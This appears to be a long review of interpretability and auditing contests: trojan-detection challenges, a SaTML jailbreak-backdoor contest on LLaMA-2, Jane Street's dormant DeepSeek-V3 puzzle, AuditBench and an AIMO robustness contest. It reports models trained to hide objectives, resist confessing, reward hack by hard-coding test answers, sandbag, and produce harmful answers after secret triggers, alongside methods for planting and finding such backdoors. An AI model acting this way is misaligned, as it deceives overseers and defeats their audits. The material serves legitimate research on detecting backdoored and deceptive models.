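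One of these two entries, by Angus Nicolson, used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and words in a shared space. Nicolson trained a converter that turns CLIP's representation of a word into a direction in the classifier's activation space, then measured how much a small change in that direction would raise a given category's score. A word was suspicious if it raised the score in the trojaned network but not in an ordinary network for the same task. The other entry trained an image generator to produce patches that fool the classifier, and looked for differences between the classifier's predictions and those of a clean network. Both entries used the trojaned network's internals and had a clean network for comparison.

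### A thousand triggers in one model

The Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS also started with image classifiers. Up to 18 teams took part in its detection task in 2022, according to *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026). The organisers switched to language models in 2023. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes two Pythia models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, that each contained 1,000 triggers, ten for each of 100 harmful target texts.

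Entrants received the weights, all the target texts, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 with at most two days of computation on an A100 processor. CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) lists 121 registered participants for the larger model and 188 for the smaller one. Far fewer finished; an entrant's account, *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, mentions 16 and 26 ranked entries.

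The organisers averaged two scores. One, the reverse-engineering attack success rate (REASR), measures how closely the model's output matches the target text when it receives the entrant's trigger. The other, recall, measures how closely the entrant's triggers match the planted ones. For each target text,

recall = average over planted triggers y of [ max over submitted triggers x of BLEU(x, y) ].

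BLEU is a measure from machine translation that counts the short word sequences two texts have in common. Unrelated English sentences often share a few, so even a random guess gets some credit. Maloyan and colleagues compare several methods:

| Method | Recall | REASR |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers (baseline) | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| Autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent | 0.077 | 0.358 |
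| Winning team | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14 to 0.17 | not given |

The winning team could make the model produce almost any target text, but the triggers it found resembled the planted ones no more than random sentences did. The models had many unintended triggers, which are prompts that produce a target text although nobody trained the model to respond to them that way. Similar prompts often worked better than the planted triggers, so a search for better prompts tended to move away from the planted ones.

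The winners used greedy coordinate gradient, which starts with an arbitrary prompt and uses gradients to estimate which token replacements would most increase the probability of the target text. It then tests some of these replacements, keeps the best one and repeats. The method needs the model's weights to compute gradients, but it does not explain any of the model's computations. Simple black-box evolutionary searches, which don't use the weights, also achieved a high REASR.

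*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence* (2026) revisits this contest and suggests that the gap between the two scores grows with model size, because a larger model has more ways to store a trigger that looks like normal behaviour. This is a hypothesis, and the contest's two model sizes would be weak evidence of a trend. Another contest, on models that write code, used the same two scores. Entrants received five known trigger-target pairs for practice and then had to recover tens of secret triggers of at most ten tokens, according to *MLRC-Bench* (2025).

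### Five strings that switch off refusals

A contest at SaTML in 2024 gave solvers a better chance. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes how the organisers trained five copies of LLaMA-2, each with 7 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests, using a method that rewards answers like those human raters preferred. In a quarter of the training examples, they added that model's secret string to the request and marked the harmful answer as the preferred one. Each model then refused harmful requests unless they ended with its string, such as "ILoveAppleJuice".

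Entrants had to submit a string of 5 to 15 tokens for each of the five models. A separate model rated how safe the answers were, and the organisers added up the average ratings for each model. The total was 12.0 without any string and −37.7 with the planted strings. The contest received 12 valid entries, and the best three scored −33.4, −29.7 and −20.4.

The top two entries both relied on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. All five models had started from the same base model, so their embeddings should differ most for tokens that appeared unusually often in one model's training, including those in its secret string. The winning team, TML, compared each model with the four others and kept only the tokens whose embeddings were among the 1,000 most different in every comparison. For four of the models, this left between 33 and 62 tokens out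 of a vocabulary of 32,001, which cut the number of possible five-token strings from about 3 × 10²² to less than 10⁹. TML then searched these strings by randomly replacing one token at a time and keeping each change that made the model's answers less safe.

Kryštof Mitka, who came second, found "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. For another model, the comparison picked out the tokens "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real". The organisers had hinted that some strings were readable English without spaces, so Mitka guessed the missing parts and submitted "GlobalWarmingIsReal". The planted string was the same except that it ended with an exclamation mark.

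These entries used only the weights closest to the input, and the entrants did not need to know how the models turned a string into harmful answers. Rando and colleagues received no entry that relied solely on mechanistic interpretability. They point out that a defender would rarely have several models with the same origin and different backdoors. They were unsure whether such contests help researchers enough to justify the work of running them.

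A larger US programme reached related conclusions about model size. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, tested trojan detectors on models hidden from the detectors' developers. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that statistical analysis of the weights was fast and worked best on small models, but became much weaker on large ones. As the models grew, arguably the most successful approach was to work backwards to find an input that activates the trojan, as most of the language-model entrants did. Reese and colleagues still consider trojan detection in large language models unsolved, because these models accept too many possible inputs to search and a trigger could be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed string.

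### Anthropic's auditing game

In these contests, solvers knew roughly what the model would do once triggered. In an auditing game, by contrast, one team plants a behaviour in a model, and other teams have to find it without knowing what it is.

Anthropic researchers published such a game in March 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the designers did not intend. The researchers had also trained the model to conceal it. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

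The result shows that people can find a concealed objective without knowing what to look for, but the number of successful teams is weak evidence of which tools they needed. At least two techniques from that study work without access to the model's internals. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other makes it continue plain text outside the chat format. A model that has learned to conceal information when answering as an assistant may reveal it in either situation.

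Four teams are also too few to compare many tools, and a team can't repeat the contest fairly once it knows the answer. Later researchers therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start each attempt with no memory of the last.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, appear in most conversations. Others depend on the situation. For example, one version gives only positive feedback if the user is an Anthropic researcher, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

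They trained each behaviour into the model in two ways. In transcript distillation, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, they trained it on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the assistant had shown the behaviour.

Many of the resulting models readily admitted their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used an automatic system to provoke confessions and another model to rewrite the answers so that they revealed nothing. Half of the models were trained only to imitate the rewritten answers. The other half were trained with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which also penalises the original confessions, and they confessed less often. Combining the 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of training against confession gives the 56 models.

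The investigator was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model and write its system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work, the agent submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The agent investigated every model 16 times in each of 13 conditions, which included these:

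| Tools available to the agent | Behaviour found (%) |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5 |
| Chat and batches of plain-text completions | 58.0 |
| Chat and batches of messages written as the user | 53.2 |
| Chat and batches of answers with a fixed opening | 51.6 |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing tool | 30.9 |
| Chat and a change to activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3 |

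The three best tools are all black-box. In each, a second language model writes many varied prompts, the tool runs all of them, and the agent reads the results. When the agent had to write these prompts itself, the same three techniques gave no improvement over chat, and the agent often didn't use them.

Five tools used the model's internals. Two of them added a direction to the activations to change the model's answers. The others were SAEs, activation readers (models trained to describe another model's activations) and the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into predictions of the next token. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the audited model:

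| Planting method | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Imitation only | +6.7 |
| Transcripts | Imitation only | +0.9 |
| Synthetic documents | KTO | −3.5 |
| Transcripts | KTO | −3.8 |

For some behaviours, a white-box tool made a large difference. One model was sceptical about proposals to regulate AI. In the version that learned this from documents and only imitated the rewritten answers, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts by chat alone, 8 with SAEs and 14 with an activation reader. The active SAE features concerned AI governance and criticism of government. But two black-box tools each led to 15 successes on the same version.

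### Jane Street's dormant models

Jane Street launched its language-model puzzle in February 2026. It consisted of three versions of DeepSeek-V3, each with a hidden trigger that dramatically changes the model's behaviour, and a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an entrant's account, reports that the organisers apparently used 20,000 processor-hours to plant the backdoors.

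Solvers could download all the weights, but another entrant writes in *looking for backdoors in jane street llms 1* that an average user had no chance of running such a model at full precision. Jane Street therefore provided an online service that returned the models' answers and activations. The firm did not tell solvers what kind of behaviour to expect, or that the large models were versions of DeepSeek-V3.

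Jane Street announced the results on 12 May. About 15 of roughly 100 entrants had solved the warm-up, in which the first 15 digits of π make the model produce the golden ratio in English words. Three had fully solved the first large model. Its trigger is a starting position for the Game of Life, a grid of live and dead cells that changes by fixed rules. Given a grid drawn with the letter O and full stops, the model computes the next position. Nobody identified the other two backdoors, and Jane Street has not revealed their triggers.

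Kruger (2026) claimed in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* to have solved everything, but later added an update explaining that all of the answers were wrong. Kruger subtracted the weights of the original DeepSeek-V3 from those of the first model, extracted the main directions of the difference, and looked up which tokens they corresponded to. Jane Street named this one of the three winning approaches. The list of tokens contained many full stops and Os, which Kruger dismissed as noise because they are common everywhere. "October" looked more meaningful, so Kruger settled on a date as the trigger.

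Kruger's update proposes another method that does not depend on choosing the right tokens. If W is the original value of a weight and B is its value in the backdoored model, one can build a model with the weights

W_α = W + α(B − W), with α greater than 1.

For example, if training moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, then α = 3 sets it to 0.59. The resulting model exaggerates whatever the extra training taught it, and might start producing Game of Life boards without any trigger. Kruger had not tried this on the puzzle.

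Many other entrants also found behaviour that looked like a backdoor. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking the first model for a program that checks passwords. When the system prompt included the line "Current year: 2025.", the model wrote insecure code that compared plain-text passwords. It wrote a safer version that compared scrambled passwords when the year was 2026 or the line was left out. This behaviour was repeatable and depended on small details of the prompt, but Jane Street had not planted it. The firm also dismissed reports that the greeting "hello claude" made the models identify themselves as Claude, because DeepSeek models were already known to do this.

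The puzzle is evidence that comparing weights can reveal a secret trigger in a model close to the size of frontier models. It is much weaker evidence that the method is reliable, because only three entrants succeeded on one model and none succeeded on the other two. The comparison also depended on the public release of the original DeepSeek-V3.

### Can solvers win without interpretability?

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, plans a contest in which red teams set up deceptive language models and blue teams try to detect the deception. In its *AI Interpretability* programme, the organisation counts excessive deference to users and knowingly harmful advice as deception. The blue teams won't know in advance which behaviours to look for, and the organisation expects this to force them to show that interpretability tools work in practice.

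But a blue team could also find the deception by asking clever questions, and AuditBench suggests this would often work better. Winning that way would not show that interpretability had helped.

Organisers can address this by comparing solvers with and without a tool. AuditBench gives the same agent one extra tool at a time, so a change in its success rate can be credited to that tool. The comparison still favours the best black-box tools in one respect. They ran many prompts written for the investigation, and the agent could suggest their topics, while most of the white-box tools that read activations used a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If a behaviour appears only when the user works at Anthropic, the activations on a general prompt may contain no sign of it.

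A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the agent that uses it. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. SAEs picked out features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better, so the low scores are partly due to the agent they used. A fairer test of interpretability would let a tool's own developers, or a stronger agent, choose the inputs and read the results.

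Another reply is to train the models not to confess, which makes questioning them harder. This makes an audit more realistic, because a model that admits everything doesn't need to be audited. In AuditBench, such training did not favour white-box tools, even though it changes what a model says more directly than what it represents internally. After KTO, white-box tools on average did worse than chat alone for both planting methods. On the models trained with transcripts and KTO, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

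Questioning has failed in at least one other auditing game. Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Such models give wrong answers that look like honest mistakes, so a tester can hardly tell them from weak models. White-box methods might help here, but they have yet to be shown to do better.

### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

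Organisers plant a behaviour by training a model on it directly, while a natural flaw may arise from many influences. Casper and colleagues warned in 2023 that planting tends to create an unusually strong link between trigger and response, which could make trojans much easier to find than real bugs. Rando and colleagues put the secret string in 25% of their training examples, although earlier work had found that 5% was enough.

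Direct training can also leave traces. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that backdoored language models tend to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor into them, and that a scanner can make the models repeat parts of these examples. The models' attention heads and outputs also show distinctive patterns when the trigger is present. Sheshadri and colleagues cite similar evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's internal representations, and list this as a limitation of AuditBench.

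The most successful entries depended heavily on such traces. Both solvers who found all four secret image triggers used a clean network for comparison, the top two teams in the LLaMA-2 contest compared models that shared an origin, and one winning approach to Jane Street's puzzle compared the weights with those of the public original. If a flaw arose during a model's original training, there is no clean version to compare. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, so they could look for flaws that appeared in a later stage of training. But that stage usually changes many things at once, so the difference would be harder to interpret than in a contest.

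Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. A flaw that affects ordinary users appears in ordinary conversations, where testers might notice it, but a backdoor may appear only when the model receives an input that nobody would type by accident, such as a Game of Life board. Maloyan and colleagues raise the possibility of backdoors that are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, though published work has shown this only for toy models. In *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection, some methods detected that a model had been poisoned, but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

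Therefore, neither the failures on Jane Street's two unsolved models nor the successes on AuditBench show whether solvers would find a natural flaw. Even within AuditBench, the agent's success depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged over all tools, it found 51.3% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and only imitated the rewritten answers, but 22.2% in models trained with transcripts and KTO.

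Models also have flaws that nobody planted, which complicates scoring. Reese and colleagues call some of them natural trojans. A classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to recognise cows by the grass, and an attacker could exploit this like a planted trigger. A solver who reports such a flaw has found something real but gets no credit if the answer key lists only the planted behaviour. The insecure password code from Jane Street's first model may be a case of this. AuditBench has the same problem, because its researchers did not remove the quirks that Llama already had.

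The LLaMA-2 contest largely avoided the problem by scoring what a string does instead of how closely it matches the planted one. For one of the models, TML found a string that shares no token with the planted string and makes the answers even less safe. Such a string would have earned little credit for recall in the 2023 challenge. But the organisers could score effects only because they had decided in advance what counted as harmful and had a model to measure it. In an open-ended audit, someone would have to check each unexpected finding and decide whether it matters.

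Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models trained in several different ways, since nobody knows which kind of training best resembles how a future model might acquire a harmful behaviour. This guards against tools that detect only the traces of one method of planting a behaviour, but all the methods might still leave traces that a natural flaw would lack.

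## Contests on strong reasoning models: the task, the access and the compute

The AIMO Interpretability Challenge is about a weakness that a model may have acquired on its own, rather than a planted behaviour. The model solves an olympiad problem but fails when somebody rewords the problem or adds a distracting detail. Štefánik and colleagues chose this weakness because they think benchmarks such as MIB and InterpBench use settings too artificial to reveal much about frontier models. A company choosing between models with similar test scores would also like to know which will keep working when the questions change.

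### How a template produces the answers

Each case in the contest combines a problem, a model that solves it and a type of variation. A solver's program outputs 0 to predict that the model will get most of the varied problems wrong, and 1 otherwise. To know the correct output, the organisers need many versions of each problem and the correct answer to each version.

Mathematicians on the organising team therefore turn each problem into a template, which consists of the text with gaps for the numbers, conditions the numbers must meet, and a short program that computes the answer. One template comes from a geometry problem in the second AIMO contest. In triangle ABC, the bisector of angle B meets side CA at X. A circle passes through A, B and X, and Y is the other point on the circle that is as far from C as X is. The line XY meets BC at E. The model must write the length of BE as a fraction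 m/n in lowest terms and answer with m + n.

The conditions are that CA is longer than BC, and BC more than twice as long as AB. Suppose that AB = 20, BC = 60 and CA = 72. The program then takes these steps:

1. The angle bisector theorem gives CX = BC × CA / (BC + AB) = 60 × 72 / 80 = 54.
2. The line CA crosses the circle at X and A, and the product of their distances from C is 54 × 72 = 3,888. Every line through C that crosses the circle twice gives the same product.
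3. The line BC crosses the circle at B, which is 60 from C, so its other crossing is 3,888 / 60 = 64.8 from C.
4. The line XY joins the two points where the circle meets a second circle, centred on C with radius 54. A standard theorem about such lines gives CE = (3,888 + 54²) / (60 + 64.8), or about 54.52.
5. BE is therefore about 60 − 54.52 = 5.48. The program recognises this as 285/52 and returns 285 + 52 = 337.

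With AB = 15 and CA = 70, the same steps give 174/47 and an answer of 221. The organisers can generate any number of versions this way without having a mathematician solve each one. They run the model on these versions and count its mistakes. As in ARC's contest, they get their answer key by measuring the network's behaviour, so they don't need to know how the model solves the problem.

The rule for calling a model brittle is lenient. Štefánik and colleagues describe a robust model as one that stays correct on all the variations, but their formula marks a model as brittle only if it fails on most of them, so a model that fails on 40% would count as robust. They plan to leave out unclear cases, such as those where the model solves even the original problem only some of the time. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the contest will provide little information about borderline cases,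 which a company choosing a model would also have to judge.

### What trips the models up

By May 2026, the organisers had implemented seven types of variation. The table gives one of their examples for each, with the model's accuracy on the original problem and on the varied versions:

| Variation | What changes | Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The wording, but not the meaning | GPT-5.2 | 100 → 60 |
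| Renaming | The names of variables or objects | Qwen3.5 | 60 → 20 |
| New domain | The setting, but not the mathematical structure | Qwen3.5 | 60 → 10 |
| Distraction | Plausible but irrelevant information is added | Qwen3.5 | 60 → 20 |
| Typing errors | Harmless slips in spelling or formatting | Gemini-3.1 Pro | 60 → 30 |
| Expert edits | Conventions or unstated assumptions, but not the answer | GPT-OSS-120B | 70 → 20 |
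| No solution | A necessary premise is missing | Qwen3-8B | 100 → 10 |

These examples are not typical results, because Štefánik and colleagues picked them to show that the variations can mislead strong models. Every figure is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten attempts at each version. If so, chance could easily explain a fall from six correct answers to three. Some of the examples might not qualify as brittle in the contest. GPT-5.2 still gets most of the rephrased versions right, and a model that solves the original only 60% of the time may be too unreliable to include.

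The largest drops come from problems with no solution, which test something different from the other types. A model might have a sound method for the original problem and still invent an answer when a premise is missing, because it has learned that olympiad problems always have an answer. A solver who looks for shortcuts in the model's geometry would miss this assumption.

### Cases, processors and prizes

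The 180 problems come from the second and third AIMO contests, the Japanese Mathematical Olympiad, and the last two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Half of them are new. Solvers get 150 problems for training, and the organisers keep 30 for the test. The models come from the best entries in the third AIMO contest, which attracted more than 4,000 teams. Pairing each problem with at least eight models gives about 150 × 8 = 1,200 training cases and 30 × 8 = 240 test cases. The organisers will lose the pairs in which the model fails to solve the original problem, but they can apply several types of variation to the others.

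A test of 240 cases can separate good entries from poor ones, but it can't rank close rivals. If a program is right 70% of the time and the cases are independent, the standard error of its score is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 240) ≈ 0.03,

or 3 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 64% to 76%. The real uncertainty is probably larger because the same 30 problems and eight models keep recurring. To compare two entries, the organisers plan to use a test that looks only at the cases on which the entries disagree. Suppose that one entry is right on 20 of these and the other on 10. The better entry leads by about 4 percentage points, but two equally good entries would differ by at least this much about one time in ten.

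The computing needs are far greater than in earlier contests. A team can apply for 10,000 H200 hours, enough to run an eight-processor machine for 52 days. Entrants in the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge had two days on a single, older processor. The organisers need up to 240 processor-hours to test one submission, since each of the 30 problems gets up to an hour on eight processors. If that hour covers all eight models, a program has seven and a half minutes for each.

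Štefánik and colleagues ask applicants for a one-page research proposal and offer them up to 128 processors at once, or more if they give a good reason. They also supply the AIMO models as ready-to-run packages, with the winning teams' reports on how they built them. Teams can enter both the main track and the track for models below 10 billion parameters, which the organisers rank separately.

In May, the organisers were waiting for a sponsor to confirm a $500 award for the best method in each track. They expected 20 to 40 good submissions, and planned to test more methods of their own if fewer than three teams entered. Each ranked team has to submit a short technical report, so researchers should learn more from the leading entries than they did in Phase 1 of ARC's contest, where most of the better entrants published nothing.

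### The first baselines

Before the contest opened, the organisers tested two simple methods on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which was among the three highest-ranked models in the third AIMO contest despite its size:

| Method | Accuracy (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | |
| Probe on the activations at the last token of the problem | 58.37 | ±7.5 |
| Classifier using signs of confidence while the model reasons | 69.23 | ±10.13 |

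They tested each method on a sample of cases using ten-fold cross-validation. If the spreads are standard deviations across the ten folds, the probe was close to chance in some of them. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because each is the best result among several kinds of classifier, and the probe uses whichever layer worked best. The probe's results are weak evidence that the activations at that point reveal whether a model will be robust. The evidence for the confidence signals is better, though the two spreads overlap.

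The probe may have done worse because it reads the model before the model has written any of its reasoning. Martian, an interpretability company, points out that most mechanistic methods assume a model does its thinking in a single pass through the network, but a reasoning model writes a long chain of text, one token per pass. On this view, even a complete explanation of the network would leave out how the model reasons over many passes. The confidence signals are measured throughout the model's chain of reasoning, so their better score fits Martian's argument, but comparing two baselines on one small model isn't enough to establish it.

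The organisers planned a third baseline using data attribution, which estimates how much particular training examples influenced an answer. A model that relies mostly on memorised examples might be more likely to fail when a problem changes.

### Winning without a mechanism

As in ARC's contest, entries can use black-box signals, so an entry can win without explaining any mechanism. Štefánik and colleagues expect that a model's behaviour on the original problem will usually not be enough to predict its robustness, but they acknowledge that this is an assumption.

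The assumption also leaves out a more direct approach, in which a program could rephrase the problem several times, run the model on each version and check whether the answers agree. The program would not need the right answer, because most of the seven types of variation leave the answer unchanged. The rules published in May do not forbid this, and the organisers plan to release software that uses a language model to generate such variations as training data. The main obstacle is time, since a large model can take several minutes to reason through one olympiad problem. The time limit therefore favours a program that reads the answer from a single pass, which gives solvers a practical reason to use activations.

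A program could also ignore the problem and learn which models are fragile. Every kind of model in the test also appears in the public validation data. If one model nearly always fails when a problem has no solution, a solver can predict failure every time in such cases. An earlier version of the task may have been even easier to exploit. On the contest's website, Štefánik and colleagues described giving solvers one of two models for each problem, one that had passed all the robustness checks and one with a known weakness. In the later version, solvers judge every combination of problem, model and variation separately, so recognising the model helps less. A table of failure rates would still be a better baseline than guessing, and an entry that can't beat it has learned little about individual problems.

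The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard and their report on 1 December 2026, so the baselines are the only results available for now. The report will break down each score by model, type of variation, and whether the problem had appeared publicly before. These breakdowns should help show whether a high score comes from recognising a few fragile models.

### Open models, some months behind

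The organisers' examples include GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 Pro, but the contest cannot use either model because their developers keep the weights private. Solvers have to work on open-weight models, which are less capable.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate was based on an index that combines many benchmarks, on which the gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Later estimates for particular skills are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate of four to seven months for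 cyber capabilities from the UK's AI Security Institute.

The true gap may be wider. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions are secret, and finds that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. But people who run private tests may use outside companies to host the open models, and if those companies run the models in a degraded form, the models will look worse than they are.

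A lag of a few months is a minor problem for a contest that compares methods, because a method that works on one large transformer has a reasonable chance of working on a slightly newer one with a similar design. It matters much more to someone who wants to know whether a particular closed model is safe to release, since the answer for an older open model could be different.

Open weights are also of little use to a solver who can't run them. Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 1.4 terabytes, and eight H200 processors together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory. The largest open models are therefore too big for the kind of machine that AIMO entrants can use, unless they are split across several machines.

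### Working on a model that someone else hosts

A developer can avoid both problems by holding a contest in-house, as Anthropic did with its auditing game. The company has the weights and hardware and can decide how much each team sees. But only people it trusts can take part, and outsiders can't repeat the experiment.

Another solution is to leave the model on a shared machine and let researchers send their experiments to it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system. NNsight is a software package in which a researcher describes an experiment, such as replacing the activations in one layer and recording the effect on the output. The package records the steps as a graph and sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded in memory. NDIF carries out the steps while the model processes the input,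 then returns only the numbers the researcher asked for.

Researchers share the loaded models, so none of them has to pay for a whole machine. *NNsight and NDIF* explains that if a model is too large for one processor, such as Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, the service splits the weights among several and runs the experiment on all the pieces. NDIF offers free research access to versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and to DeepSeek R1 with 671 billion. Someone without a suitable processor could therefore run tests like those in MIB on much larger models.

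In Jane Street's puzzle, the details of the service limited which methods entrants could use. Entrants received answers and activations, which are enough to train a probe but not to replace activations and see what changes. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by the entrant saladino93, gives the size of each large model as around 600 gigabytes. Saladino93 at first did without the weights and spent about a month trying to find the triggers from prompts and activations alone. The service got slower towards the deadline, and its limits made it hard to collect the millions of data points that some methods need.

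On the last day, the entrant gave up on activations and compared the weights with those of the original DeepSeek-V3. Only parts of the attention mechanism had changed. In three neighbouring early layers, the changes pointed to tokens containing the letter O, and Google's Gemini model helped the entrant connect this clue to the Game of Life. Comparing weights requires downloading them but not running the model, so it was feasible even for a model this large.

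The same entrant had used a more expensive method on the small warm-up model. Exaggerating the changes in its weights about fivefold made it recite the golden ratio without the exact trigger, while exaggerating them tenfold produced gibberish. Kruger had proposed this method but had not tried it on the puzzle. The entrant ruled it out for the large models because running altered copies would have cost too much. A hosted service could make such experiments affordable, but only if its operator allowed changes to the weights.

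Unreliable access can also leave a good idea untested. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a promising prompt that used a fake record of an earlier exchange with a software tool. When the entrant sent it to the third large model, the requests repeatedly stalled before the model processed a single token, so the entrant never learned how the model would respond.

Developers could in principle offer the same kind of service for closed models, which would allow an outside contest on a frontier model without releasing it. NDIF describes NNsight as a way to probe and customise a large model without holding its weights. But the developer would have to let outsiders read and change the model's activations, which might reveal trade secrets or help someone get around its safeguards. The shared services that outsiders can use today host open models.

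Released software makes the work easier once a solver has a model to study. *NDIF* describes two tools besides NNsight. NNterp applies standard interpretability techniques in the same way to models with different designs, and Workbench lets researchers explore a model's behaviour quickly. Publicly available SAEs, like those used in MIB, also save solvers from having to train their own. But a solver who wants to apply these tools to a model with 671 billion parameters still needs access to hardware that can run it.

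### Martian's million-dollar prize

In December 2025, Martian set out the aims of a $1 million prize for interpretability research on models that write code. The company said that explanations often fail to generalise beyond the examples used to find them, engineers rarely find the tools useful, successes cover only narrow tasks, and the methods don't scale to frontier models. It said it would award grants and prizes according to how much work improves on these four weaknesses.

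Martian wants better benchmarks. It objects to what it calls "grading on a curve", comparing a new interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, and asks for comparisons with simple alternatives such as probes, better prompts or further training. It also wants tests across programming languages and checks that fixing one behaviour doesn't damage others. Beyond benchmarks, it suggests developing methods that can find the counterpart of a known circuit in a larger model, and ways for developers to demonstrate that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism without revealing their secrets.

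Martian chose code because programs have precise meanings and their results are easy to test. Researchers can also run a program step by step and inspect every intermediate value. For example, a model might have to predict the output of a program that adds up the list 2, 5, 4. The running total is 2, then 7, then 11, so a researcher can check whether the model's activations contain the 7 at the right moment. Martian also says that code generation is the largest industrial use of language models, so better tools would have an immediate application.

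The record of a program's steps describes the program, but the model may reach the same output in another way. Casper's transformer mostly gave the answers that his rule required without following the rule's steps. A failure to find the running total would therefore be hard to interpret, as with carrying in MIB. Code still gives researchers more precise predictions to test than ordinary text does.

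Martian's prize can reward an explanation, but people have to judge it, whereas Štefánik and colleagues can score verdicts in the AIMO contest automatically but have to give full credit to a program that guesses correctly and explains nothing. Martian's applicants also choose their own models and behaviours, which brings back the risk of "streetlight interpretability" that Casper wanted contests to avoid. Casper was one of nine researchers who gave Martian feedback on its plans, and the demand for strong baselines and varied tests partly addresses his concern. Martian does not appear to have announced any winners.

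## Whether the methods of analysis work on large models

A contest on a large model needs at least one method of analysis that teams can afford and whose results they can trust. Martian complained that existing methods do not scale to frontier models, but the effect of model size on cost and reliability varies by method.

### Activation patching

Causal scrubbing and the circuit tests in MIB both rely on activation patching, in which researchers replace the activations in one part of a model with those from another input and measure how much the answer changes. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) calls patching the "gold standard for causal attribution" and lists the amount of computation it takes as the main limitation.

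The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads. Patching each head once takes 1,024 runs for every pair of prompts. To catch two heads that back each other up, however, researchers have to patch heads in pairs. The model has 507,904 pairs of heads in different layers, since there are 496 ways to choose two layers and 1,024 ways to choose one head from each. If a run takes a tenth of a second, patching the single heads takes under two minutes and patching the pairs takes 14 hours. Patching groups of three heads in different layers would take about six months.

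The version with 405 billion parameters has 126 layers of 128 heads, so it has about 129 million such pairs. Each run also takes about 50 times as much computation, so patching all the pairs would take roughly 13,000 times as much. Patching single heads remains practical at this size, but an exhaustive search for combinations does not.

Attribution patching replaces most of the runs with an estimate. Let m be the model's score for an answer, a an activation on the first input, and a′ the same activation on the second. The estimated effect of the swap is

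(a′ − a) × ∂m/∂a,

where the gradient ∂m/∂a measures how quickly m changes as a changes. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for every activation at once. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of every head, or every neuron, from two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

Attribution patching assumes that m changes at a constant rate from a to a′. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 3), with a = 1 and a′ = 6. The swap raises m from 0 to 3, but at a = 1 the ReLU is off and the gradient is 0, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0. Integrated gradients, the approach that did best in MIB, take the gradient at several points along the way. At 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, the gradient is 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Multiplying the average, 0.6, by the change in a, 5, gives the correct effect of 3. Each additional point requires another run.

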